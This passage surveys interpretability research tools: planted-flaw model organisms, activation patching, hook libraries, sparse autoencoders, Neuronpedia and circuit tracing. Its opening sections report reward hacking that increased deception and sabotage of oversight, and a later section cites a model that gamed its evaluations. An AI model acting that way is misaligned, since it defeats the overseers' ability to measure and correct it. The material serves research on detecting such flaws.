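### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Many Alzheimer's treatments worked in mice and failed in patients, and a tool that finds planted flaws might similarly miss natural ones. Minder and colleagues give the strongest reason for concern. They found that the difference between the activations of altered and original models revealed the subject of the extra training, even on the first few words of random web text. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, for example, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no such trace. A tool could therefore pass a test on planted flaws by picking up a signal that natural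 flaws lack.

Other evidence suggests that planting a flaw can make it harder to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied three harmless quirks planted in a small OLMo model with up to seven training recipes. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models. Two of them gave false baking advice equally often, but on ordinary questions one answered normally and the other kept repeating itself. Across the 19, a simple tool that translates activations into words revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general ability (its success had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a knowledge test). Nineteen models is a small sample, but the result means that a tool's poor score may reflect a damaged model rather than a weak tool.

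The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible. In their tests, this removed most of the trace but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data indiscriminately, because it made some models worse at conversation. They prefer to average the altered model's weights with the original's. Researchers can then choose the mixture that keeps the flaw while doing the least damage.

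Emergent misalignment may be less common outside such experiments. The OpenAI team mostly fine-tuned on wrong answers that GPT-4o itself had written on request. When they used errors written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. They also tried reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, for instance by writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. On real coding tasks, this increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. However, Domingues and colleagues cite later 2025 work in which reward hacking during a company's own production training did cause it. Emergent misalignment can therefore arise without anyone deliberately inducing it, at least under some conditions.

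Averaging can make an altered model more like its original, but the planted flaw may still work differently from a natural one. To test whether it does, researchers would need naturally misaligned models in which they already understood the internal causes of the misalignment, and would have to compare planted and natural flaws in the same original model.

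## What do shared code libraries do for interpretability?

Researchers who download an open-weight model can't easily observe its internal computation, because ordinary software for running a model returns the output and discards most of the activations. Interpretability researchers therefore share code libraries that record and change activations, much as Morgan's group sent out crossing methods along with its flies.

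### Hooks and activation patching

A hook is a piece of code that a researcher attaches at a named point in a model, without editing the model's own code. When the computation reaches that point, the hook receives the activation. It can record the activation and pass it on unchanged, or return a replacement that all later layers use. *The Hook System*, a documentation page for the widely used library TransformerLens, shows a short hook that sets the output of one attention head to zero.

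With hooks, activation patching takes three runs. In the clean prompt of the example about Mary and John at the shop, John gives the drink, so the right answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives it instead. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next word, and the researcher subtracts the score for "John" from the score for "Mary".

1. On the clean prompt, the model favours Mary by 3.5. A hook records the activations.
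2. On the corrupted prompt, the difference is −1.0, so the model favours John.
3. On the corrupted prompt again, a hook replaces one activation with its clean value. The difference rises to 2.6.

The first two runs differ by 3.5 − (−1.0) = 4.5. The patch restored 2.6 − (−1.0) = 3.6 of this, or 80 per cent, so the activation carries much of the information that separates the two prompts. These numbers are invented, but 3.5 is realistic. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 3.484 for GPT-2 small on sentences of this kind. A difference of that size makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one.

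Recovery percentages can overlap. If one head passes information to another, patching either of them might restore 80 per cent, and the two figures would add up to 160. A recovery of 80 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the activation accounts for 80 per cent of the result. A head can also look important in one test and unnecessary in another. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested three heads that an earlier study had identified as copying the right name. When they replaced one head's output at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt, replacing any of these three lowered the score more than replacing any other head. But when they replaced all three outputs with averages, the score went from 3.484 to 3.520, so the model did no worse, and other heads may have taken over.

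Patching is also slow. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads takes a separate run, and the model has thousands of connections between components. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues describe a shortcut called attribution patching in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). It estimates a patch's effect from the slope of the score, which is how fast the score changes as an activation changes. If an activation is 0.5 higher on the clean prompt and the score rises by 3 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. One forward and backward pass through the model gives the slopes for every connection. The estimate can be wrong if the score doesn't change in a straight line, so researchers still need to check important results with real patches.

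### Why code written for one model fails on another

Researchers usually run open-weight models with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which names and arranges the parts of a model differently for each model family. For example, the list of layers is "transformer.h" in GPT-2 but "model.layers" in Llama (Dumas 2025, *nnterp*). A patching experiment written for GPT-2 therefore fails with an error on Llama until someone rewrites it.

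*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether circuits found in one model exist in other families, as the universality hypothesis predicts. Few researchers will test this on a dozen families if each one needs new code.

Neel Nanda released TransformerLens in 2022 after leaving the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers had a good internal tool called Garcon. In the TransformerLens documentation, he recalls getting "extremely frustrated" with the public software for looking inside models. TransformerLens rebuilt every model in one common format, so a given layer or head had the same name in all of them. But contributors had to reimplement each model family by hand, and any mistake made the copy behave differently from the original.

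NNsight keeps the original model and wraps it in code that can read and change its activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an extension of PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. Its users study exactly the model that the developer released, but they also have to use the developer's names for its parts. Dumas's library, nnterp, adds common names to NNsight, so that the same line of code retrieves the output of layer 5 in GPT-2, Llama or Gemma.

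In April 2026 TransformerLens also switched to wrapping. Its main maintainer, Jonah Larson, explained in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) that support for new models had lagged behind the field. The new version keeps the Hugging Face original and uses an adapter to translate each model family's names into common ones. It supports 48 families, up from about two dozen at the previous major release, and these include some 9,000 models.

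| Library | What it does with a model | Names of parts | Work needed for a new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens, before 2026 | Rebuilds it | The same for all models | Rewriting the whole model |
| NNsight | Wraps the original | Different for each family | None, but users must adapt their own code |
| nnterp | Wraps the original through NNsight | The same for all models | A list of matching names, if the automatic ones fail |
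| TransformerLens 3.0 | Wraps the original | The same for all models | An adapter |

The libraries have therefore mostly converged on running the original model and using shared names for its parts, whereas Morgan's group had to change the fly itself.

### Running models that are too large for most groups

A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, which is more than most university groups have on their graphics cards. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a US service that keeps such models loaded on shared machines. A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight on a laptop, and the library sends the instructions to NDIF, which runs them and returns the results. According to NDIF's *NNsight*, registration is free and anyone can use its Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models. NDIF resembles the marine stations where squid physiologists shared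 a place to work, but researchers can use it without traveling.

A German-led group tested a European counterpart, eDIF, in May and June 2025. The pilot had 16 researchers from seven countries, chosen from 29 applicants (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025, *eDIF*). The server had eight graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each. A 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model took five cards, an 8-billion-weight model took two, and GPT-2 small took the last one. GPT-2 small needs less than a gigabyte, but the system could not put two models on the same card, so most of that card's memory went unused.

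Users sent more than 700 requests on the busiest day and rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5. These figures are encouraging, but the organisers had selected people who wanted this kind of access. The server sometimes froze, and activations took a long time to download. The 70-billion-weight model has 80 layers, and each layer outputs 8,192 numbers for every word or piece of a word. Recording all of them takes about 1.3 megabytes per word or piece, so a thousand words would take more than a gigabyte. Researchers can avoid much of this downloading by analysing the activations on the server and retrieving only the result.

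Some research also needs far more speed than ordinary hooks allow. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* gives the example of collecting activations for 3 billion words or pieces of words, perhaps to train a sparse autoencoder. This would take about a year at 100 per second, but little more than a day at 30,000 per second. Programs called inference engines, such as vLLM, reach such speeds by processing many requests together. But they also save time by switching off features that let developers alter the model as it runs, as *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) explains.

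Several teams have now put hooks back into vLLM. The most ambitious version is interp-engine, which Johnny Lin of the feature browser Neuronpedia released in August 2026. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports that standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result. interp-engine offers 34 standard hook points, with the same names in models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4.

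Lin reports that interp-engine processes over 40 times as much text per second as Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large recent model. In one demonstration, it finished the same task about seven times faster. Much of this gain probably comes from vLLM itself. *vLLM-Lens* reports that a rival tool of the same name ran 8 times faster than Transformers and nearly 45 times faster than TransformerLens, but about 20 per cent slower than plain vLLM. The tool was tested on the cluster it had been tuned for, and a forthcoming version of NNsight was just as fast on a single graphics card. Such figures are therefore a poor guide to which library will be fastest a few months later.

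Access to large models affects what researchers can find. *vLLM-Lens* cites a 2026 study by Read and colleagues, which found that GLM-5, a model with about 750 billion weights, gamed its evaluations. Smaller models did not show this behaviour, so a group limited to small models would have missed it.

### How a shared library can spread a mistake

Lin's team checked interp-engine on more than 50 models by comparing its results with those of Transformers and other interpretability engines. The team found several incorrect outputs in the other engines and helped correct them. Lin doesn't say which engines were wrong or how, but TransformerLens' *Releases* gives examples of what such errors can look like. Version 2.8.0 added Llama 3.1, and version 2.8.1 corrected its "rotary base", a setting that affects how the model tracks word positions. Version 2.3.0 added a Gemma 2 model, and the next release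 corrected the scale of its attention.

If two laboratories had both studied Llama 3.1 with version 2.8.0, they would have got matching but wrong activations, and might have taken the match as confirmation. The same thing can happen with a faulty yeast strain. Programmers can correct a library for everyone within days, much faster than laboratories can replace a strain in hundreds of freezers. But published results stay wrong until somebody reruns the experiment.

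An error in underlying software can affect several libraries at once. In 2025, version 4.54 of Transformers changed what the layers of Llama and Qwen return. Before, a layer returned a package whose first item was the activations for all the texts being processed. After the change, it returned the activations alone, so code that still asked for the first item could get the activations for only the first text, with no error message. Dumas writes that the change caused "silent bugs in many interpretability experiments". nnterp runs a few tests whenever it loads a model, such as checking that activations have the expected shape, and these caught the change on the first day.

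Inference engines have silent errors too. University of Washington's *Ekka* (2026) collected 90 of them from public reports on vLLM and its rival SGLang. One took developers three months to trace. In the affected model, five of every six layers should use only nearby words while the sixth uses words further back, but a wrong setting restricted every layer to nearby words. The model still produced text. An interpretability researcher studying it could have concluded that it had no way to use distant words, when the software had switched that ability off.

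When two versions of a model give slightly different outputs, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a bug or rounding, because computers store numbers with limited precision. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends rerunning both versions at much higher precision. If the outputs differed by 0.001 because of rounding, the difference should shrink about a hundred-million-fold, to roughly 0.00000000001. If it stays near 0.001, there is a bug. The test takes little compute but requires two versions of the model, which is one reason to have more than one library.

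### Many libraries compared with one standard fly

By mid-2026 there were many libraries. In *INTERPRETO*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) compare their own library with eleven other tools just for finding and labelling features. Seth and colleagues complain that each paper's method for finding circuits comes with its own code, and that the file formats are incompatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly complain that users who combine libraries have to translate one library's names and outputs into another's.

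Both teams responded by writing another library. Seth and colleagues' CircuitKIT brings together 13 methods of finding circuits and saves their results in one format. Murano, from Bayat Makou and colleagues, lets researchers assemble an experiment from standard steps, such as recording, patching and scoring. These libraries could reduce the fragmentation if many people adopt them, but otherwise they will add to it. They are also hard to keep up to date. CircuitKIT came out in July 2026 using version 2 of TransformerLens, three months after version 3 had replaced it. AI has also made new tools very cheap to write. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, put the cost at "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt", and they started a public directory because people could not find what others had built.

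This weakens the comparison with the fly less than it might seem, because the standard strain in interpretability is the model file, and the libraries are more like the bottles, food and crossing methods. Researchers who use different libraries can still study identical models. Bayat Makou and colleagues in effect tested this by using Murano to repeat an earlier study of Llama 2. The original researchers had found a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Adding it to false statements moved the model 85 per cent of the way towards treating them as true in the original study, and 88 per cent with Murano. Subtracting it from true statements moved the model 97 per cent of the way towards treating them as false in the original study, and 98 per cent with Murano. The results differed more in a related test of how well simple classifiers could tell true statements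 from false ones, where the largest gap was more than 10 percentage points.

But a library's settings can change results, as damp bottles did for Morgan's group. Before version 3.0, TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights by default to make its activations easier to analyse. One adjustment, centring, subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each number in it, so that 4, 1, 1 becomes 2, −1, −1. The model's predictions stay essentially the same, but a sparse autoencoder trained on uncentred activations may give misleading features for centred ones. TransformerLens' migration guide calls the switch to unadjusted weights the biggest change in behaviour for users. Two papers on the same model can therefore report different activations at the same point without either being wrong.

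The choice of measure causes a bigger problem. Researchers call a circuit faithful if the model keeps its behaviour after they disable everything outside the circuit. They can disable a component by setting its output to zero, to an average, or to its value on another prompt. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this choice can reverse the ranking of methods. For example, method A's circuit might preserve 90 per cent of the behaviour with averages and 50 per cent with zeros, while method B's preserves 80 per cent with averages and 70 per cent with zeros. Since each paper's code usually fixes one choice, readers can't tell from the published scores which method is better.

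Yeast researchers could combine their deletion screens because they shared strains, gene names and a measure, growth. Interpretability researchers have the same models and increasingly the same names, but no agreed measure. A common measure would probably do more than a single library to help them combine their results, and any library could implement it.

With a single library, researchers would also lose the comparisons between libraries that exposed the errors. Those comparisons are only useful if the libraries are independent, and many are not. Murano runs on nnterp, which runs on NNsight, which usually runs models from Transformers, so an error in Transformers could produce the same wrong result in all three. A result that holds in both Transformers and vLLM is better evidence than one that holds in three libraries built on Transformers.

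## What do feature browsers add?

A code library can record an activation, but the recording is only a list of numbers, often thousands for each word of a text. A sparse autoencoder can rewrite that list as a sum of a few features. But training one for a large model is expensive, and someone then has to work out what each feature stands for. Feature browsers are websites where researchers share features and their guesses about what each one means.

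### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder, which picks features, and a decoder, which adds them up again. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe Google DeepMind's version, which works in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a score for every feature in the dictionary.
2. It changes a score to zero unless the score is above that feature's threshold. Usually only a few features stay active.
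3. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its score and adds up the results.

The sum should be close to the original activation. In the basic version, training adjusts the weights and thresholds to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here x is the activation and x̂ is the reconstruction, so the first term is the squared error. The second term is the number of active features, ‖f‖₀, times a penalty λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and few would stand for anything recognisable.

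Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3.1, 3.9), and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0) for San Francisco, (0, 1) for bridges, and (0.6, 0.8) for the Golden Gate Bridge. If only the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, with a score of 4.98, the reconstruction is about (2.99, 3.98) and the squared error is about 0.02. If the San Francisco and bridge features are active instead, with scores of 3.1 and 3.9, the reconstruction is exact but uses two features.

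With λ = 0.1, the first solution has a loss of 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12 and the second has a loss of 0.2, so training favours the single Golden Gate feature. With λ = 0.01, the losses are 0.03 and 0.02, so training favours the pair. Both solutions describe the activation well, so the features researchers find depend partly on their choice of λ.

### Why researchers share dictionaries

A dictionary of 262,000 features for activations of 5,000 numbers each has about 2.6 billion weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder, and researchers often want a dictionary for every layer. The training data take up even more space. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues estimate in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025) that storing the activations of every layer of a small Llama model for a billion words or pieces of words takes more than 130 terabytes. Most groups have to use a small store of activations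 that they keep refilling.

The largest shared collection is Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025. It covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Its dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million features, of which roughly 10 to 150 are active at a time. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion weights, about 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has. Few universities could afford this, and it would be wasteful for every laboratory to repeat it.

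Sharing also gives people a common default. For most purposes, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the dictionaries with 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time. If most users follow this advice, their results will refer to the same features, much as fly laboratories that kept the same strain could use the same map.

Researchers can load these dictionaries with SAELens, an open library that also trains new ones. A user gives the name of a collection and of one dictionary in it, and SAELens downloads the file. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which compares sparse autoencoders with a simpler alternative, shows how this helps outsiders. It used dictionaries from Google DeepMind and from OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai, and loading each set took only a short name. It also used transcoders, a related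 kind of dictionary, but SAELens could not load them at the time, so someone had to pick the files by hand. For three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers knew of no public transcoders. The comparisons a small group can make can therefore depend on what others have shared.

EleutherAI estimated that having a language model label 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open-weight model, $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about $200,000 with earlier methods. At those rates, labelling 50 million features would cost about $43,000 to $6.7 million.

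### A feature page on Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started the feature browser Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it soon became a game, with pixel art and leaderboards, in which players explained what neurons respond to. Players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin dropped the game and began building tools for researchers.

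In October 2026 Neuronpedia offered a search over 50 million features and other vectors, and more than five terabytes of data. The 50 million figure probably leaves some features out, because Chanin, Hanna and colleagues had already counted more than 64 million from Gemma Scope 2 alone in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (2026). The site is free, and its listed supporters are Decode Research (which also develops SAELens), Anthropic, and several philanthropic funds, including Open Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund.

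A feature page on Neuronpedia normally shows the texts in which the feature was most active, with the relevant words highlighted. It also lists the next words that the feature makes more likely. For feature 1566 in one of the dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, these include "retriever", "rod" and the Arabic word for "gate". Neuronpedia reports that this feature is active on 0.053 per cent of words and pieces of words, or about one in 1,900.

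Language models wrote the short labels above these after seeing examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described feature 1566 as references to the Golden Gate landmark in San Francisco. Three other models connected it with the word "Golden" in the names of awards, teams or other things. The list of next words suggests that all four labels are too narrow, since golden retrievers and goldenrod are neither landmarks nor awards. The feature may simply respond to the word "golden" and help the model predict what follows.

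A visitor can check this guess with the live test, which runs the model on any text and shows where the feature is active. If the feature is active on "golden retriever" but not on "the red bridge in San Francisco", Claude's label is wrong. *Announcing Neuronpedia Platform for Accelerating Research* calls such tests crucial because the strongest examples can mislead. If the top ten all mention one bridge, for instance, a reader won't see the thousands of weaker examples that don't.

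The visitor can also steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. When Google DeepMind strengthened a set of pirate features this way, a Gemma 3 model that would normally deny having personal preferences said it loved plundering. Steering shows how a feature affects the output, which the visitor can't learn from the top texts because they show only when the feature is active.

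Feature browsers also give each feature a permanent web address made up of the model, the dictionary and the feature's number. A researcher can put the link in a paper, and a reader who doubts the interpretation can test it within a minute, without a graphics card or any code.

### How other groups extended Anthropic's circuit tracing

*Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes a method for explaining how a model reached its answer, which a list of active features does not show. The method uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of one step of the model's computation from its input. If researchers also fix the model's attention at its values for one prompt, the features' effects on one another add together.

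In the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the Dallas feature might have a score of 4, with each unit adding 0.5 to the score of a Texas feature. The method would then draw an arrow of strength 2 from Dallas to Texas. Repeating this for every pair of features and deleting the weak arrows gives an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from the prompt to the answer. The graph also contains "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.

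Anthropic had tested the method on its own closed models, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments. On 29 May 2025 it released an open-source library called circuit-tracer. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as fellows in an Anthropic programme, and Decode Research built an interface for it on Neuronpedia, where anyone could type in a prompt and get a graph.

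The fellows did not have to train transcoders for Gemma 2, because they could build on those Google DeepMind had released nine months earlier with its first Gemma Scope collection. DeepMind had thought these transcoders weaker than its sparse autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (2024) covers them only in an appendix, which reports that they distorted the model's predictions more than comparable sparse autoencoders did.

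In August 2025 researchers from five organisations published their joint study, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*.

| Organisation | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The method, and supervision of the fellows who wrote circuit-tracer |
| Google DeepMind | The Gemma transcoders, and faster code for training new ones |
| EleutherAI | A second library for making graphs, and a training library for groups with few graphics cards |
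| Goodfire | Its own version of the method, and a study of how GPT-2 compares numbers |
| Decode Research | The public interface, where visitors had made more than 7,000 graphs |

Four teams also split the work of training and comparing eleven types of transcoder. Lin (2025) thinks this work would have been burdensome for a single team and taken longer (*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*).

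Many of Anthropic's findings held up in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, although it also showed a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. Lin describes how researchers checked the graph by steering the model. When they suppressed the Texas features, the model answered Albany, the capital of New York. When they suppressed the "capital" features, it answered Texas, and when they added a California feature, it answered Sacramento. One would expect these answers if the graph is right, so they are much better evidence than the graph alone.

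The more compute-intensive transcoders that Anthropic had used, in which a feature can affect several later layers, also did better than the simpler kind. Adding a direct linear path around the transcoder's features did not help overall on GPT-2, but it gave some advantage on a small Llama model, and McDougall and colleagues found that it helped on Gemma 3 1B. A group that had tested only GPT-2 would probably have abandoned the design.

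Other results suggested that the graphs may leave out important structure. Earlier research had found that language models represent numbers along a spiral and add them by a kind of trigonometry. In the attribution graphs, addition instead looked like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of numbers. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders break up geometric patterns because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. In some graphs, the error nodes were so prominent that nobody could follow the important steps.

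Several of the people who checked the method also invented it, and Anthropic helps to fund the website. The most independent support comes from Goodfire and EleutherAI, which wrote their own code. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire tested its version on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It found sensible features that favour numbers above 11, but also one that favours even numbers after an odd one, which doesn't help with this task. These results differed somewhat from those of an earlier study that used other methods on the same behaviour.

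### Did the open code make this work possible?

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *circuit-tracer* that technical difficulty had held back research on circuits. There were already several libraries for training dictionaries and plenty of research that used them, but little research that connected features into circuits. Only one library could find such circuits, and open-source work had not gone beyond models of 2 billion weights. circuit-tracer handles models of up to 14 billion weights and needs only a prompt, while earlier tools required a dataset.

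EleutherAI wrote its own library at about the same time, so outsiders would probably have had working code within months anyway. That weakens what otherwise looks like a case of an open tool triggering a small takeoff. Lin writes that Anthropic's researchers also spent significant time helping other organisations understand the method and implement it properly. These groups, like the early builders of probe microscopes, therefore had personal help as well as published material. However, most of the people who made the thousands of graphs on Neuronpedia presumably never spoke to anyone at Anthropic.

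The OpenMOSS group then extended circuit tracing to attention. Circuit tracing holds attention fixed, so its graphs can't explain why a model attended to one word and not another. In April 2025 OpenMOSS had published a way to replace a model's attention with thousands of simpler heads, only a few of which are active at once. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that, in automated tests, these heads were about as easy to interpret as the features of sparse autoencoders. The group later combined them with transcoders, and in April 2026 Neuronpedia added the resulting graphs, which show the pairs of features that draw the model's attention from one word to another. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers them for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, so it is too early to say how well the extension works in general.

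People who were not involved in the original work have also built on it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automatically groups related features, which users otherwise do by hand, and Neuronpedia can display the groups. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a version of Gemma 3 that also takes in images. Lin and colleagues describe a tool that uses a technique from systems biology to search the graphs for recurring patterns. Michael Kenney, who made it, has a background in the physical sciences. These projects had a common file format and public graphs to start from.

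### How labels go wrong

The labels for feature 1566 at least all point to the word "golden", but Neuronpedia shows three labels for a feature of Gemma 3 27B that have almost nothing in common: names in many languages, technical descriptions of network communication, and Slavic patronymics such as those ending in "-ovich". Two of these came from the same labelling method with different language models, so the choice of model alone can change the label. The feature's listed activity is 0.000 per cent, which suggests that the models had very few examples to work from.

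Labelling models usually receive only a small sample of the text that activates a feature. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method, for example, gives the model 24 words or pieces of words around each point of strongest activity, and the ten next words that the feature promotes most. A feature with one meaning in its strongest examples and another in its weaker ones will get a label for the first meaning only.

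To score labels automatically, McDougall and colleagues give a language model a label and a shuffled set of texts, and ask it to pick out the texts that activate the feature. This catches labels that are plainly wrong but may miss ones that are too broad. If a feature responds only to tennis, the label "sport" could still get a perfect score, because few of the other texts are likely to be about any sport. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite research in which automatic labelling produced plausible explanations even for random networks, so a plausible label is weak evidence that a feature means anything.

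Having people write the labels may not prevent mistakes, since EleutherAI found that people and language models wrote similar explanations. No group of experts could read 50 million pages either. A wrong label does the most harm when someone searches for a topic, picks a feature by its label and builds a circuit on it without testing. Neuronpedia makes wrong labels easier to notice by showing competing labels together, each with the name of the model that wrote it.

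### Compared with a stock centre and WormBase

SAELens and the public dictionary files do roughly the job of a stock centre, but their contents are harder to check. Staff at the worm stock centre can compare a mutant with its description, whereas McDougall and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder.

Neuronpedia is more like WormBase, since it gives each feature a fixed name and gathers information about it in one place. But WormBase had curators to add new findings, whereas Neuronpedia relies on its users to comment on features and add them to lists. Neither of the two features described here had a comment or was in any list. Two pages out of millions are weak evidence, but they suggest that many pages contain only what a program added when the page was created.

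Both kinds of database depend on outside funding. Neuronpedia would be easier to rescue than WormBase, because anyone can download its data and code and run a copy. The live tests would be the hardest part to keep going because they need graphics cards.

The comparison is weakest in what the catalogue lists. A gene was in the worm before anyone described it, even if the reference sequence lacked it, whereas a feature depends partly on how the dictionary was trained. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones, and a different penalty may merge two, as in the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. The random starting weights also affect which features appear. Paulo and Belrose found this instability in three language models, and it was worse with a popular recent dictionary design than with an older one. They conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the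 activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

The features still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data in which they had planted features that each covered several directions. The autoencoders found the right groups of directions, but each autoencoder divided the groups up differently. Steering along a direction also affects the model, whichever dictionary the direction came from.

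Unlike a yeast gene's name, a label such as "Feature 1566" identifies a feature only within one dictionary for one model, which limits how results can accumulate. When Google replaced Gemma 2 with Gemma 3, researchers could not carry over any feature numbers. They had to match features by their behaviour or start again.

To confirm another laboratory's discovery of a feature, researchers need to find it again in a separately trained dictionary, not just in the same shared one. Gemma Scope 2 makes this possible in some cases, because for four layers of each model it includes extra dictionaries that differ only in their random starting weights.

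## Did shared tools make interpretability grow, and did they steer it?

Interpretability researchers got most of their shared tools between 2022 and 2025, while their field was growing quickly. In the same years, language models became widely known, and AI companies and safety organisations hired people to study them. The tools, the publicity or the hiring could explain the growth.

### How fast did the field grow?

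In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences. They found 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The conferences also grew, from 12,121 papers in 2023 to 19,800 in 2025, but the topic's share still rose from about one paper in 930 to one in 200.

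A keyword count misses researchers who traced a circuit without using the phrase, and it includes those who added a fashionable phrase to work they were doing anyway. The *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* come from an older series of meetings on interpreting language networks, so some of the growth may be a change of name. The count also depends on the database. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for the same phrase in Scopus, a large index of scholarly publications, returned 3 papers for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. Scopus covers far more than five conferences, yet the search returned fewer papers than the conference count for both 2023 and 2024. In both counts, the field at least doubled between those years, but neither count reliably measures its size. Both also leave out much of what AI companies publish on their own websites.

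Workshops are another rough measure of growth. The field's first academic workshop was in 2024 at ICML, one of the five conferences. Its announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, calls it a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy, so the growth must have started earlier. The second, at NeurIPS in 2025, drew more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third.

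The third workshop, at ICML in 2026, received more than twice as many submissions as the second had seven months earlier. Submissions to ICML itself rose from 9,653 in 2024 (Paper Copilot, *ICML 2024 Venue Overview*) to 23,918 in 2026 (Heidelberg University, *ICML 2026*, 2026). At a steady growth rate, that is about 30 per cent every seven months, so the workshop grew much faster than the conference. But AI has made papers quicker to write, so submissions may have grown faster than the number of researchers.

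Figures on tool use are also flawed. Automated tests may download a library every time they run, so downloads overstate the number of users. Citations understate that number, because many people use a library without citing it. The 7,000 graphs that visitors had made on Neuronpedia by August 2025 could have come from a few hundred enthusiasts or several thousand people who each tried it once.

### Language models, hiring and training

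The most obvious rival explanation for interpretability's growth is the success of language models. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. If interpretability had grown only as fast as language-model research after 2023, its 13 papers that year would have become about 51 in 2025. There were 100, so the boom in language models could account for roughly half of the 2025 total. This estimate is crude, because a few more or fewer interpretability papers in 2023 would change it considerably.

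The rest of the growth need not have come from tools. Several other topics grew about as fast between 2024 and 2025. Papers on flow matching, a method for generating images and other data, went from 30 to 118, and papers on state space models, an alternative design for language models, went from 11 to 42. Khanbayov and Kurban listed these topics because they were growing quickly, so the list is not a fair sample. Still, it shows that papers on a new AI topic can almost quadruple in a year without hooks or feature browsers.

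Companies and safety organisations also employed many of the people who did the research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) was written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and FAR AI, as well as from universities. Training programmes brought in newcomers. MATS, a programme for AI safety researchers, gave its summer 2024 group ten weeks of research in Berkeley, California, on subjects that included interpretability. One member of that group co-founded Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, so the programme also helped to produce a tool.

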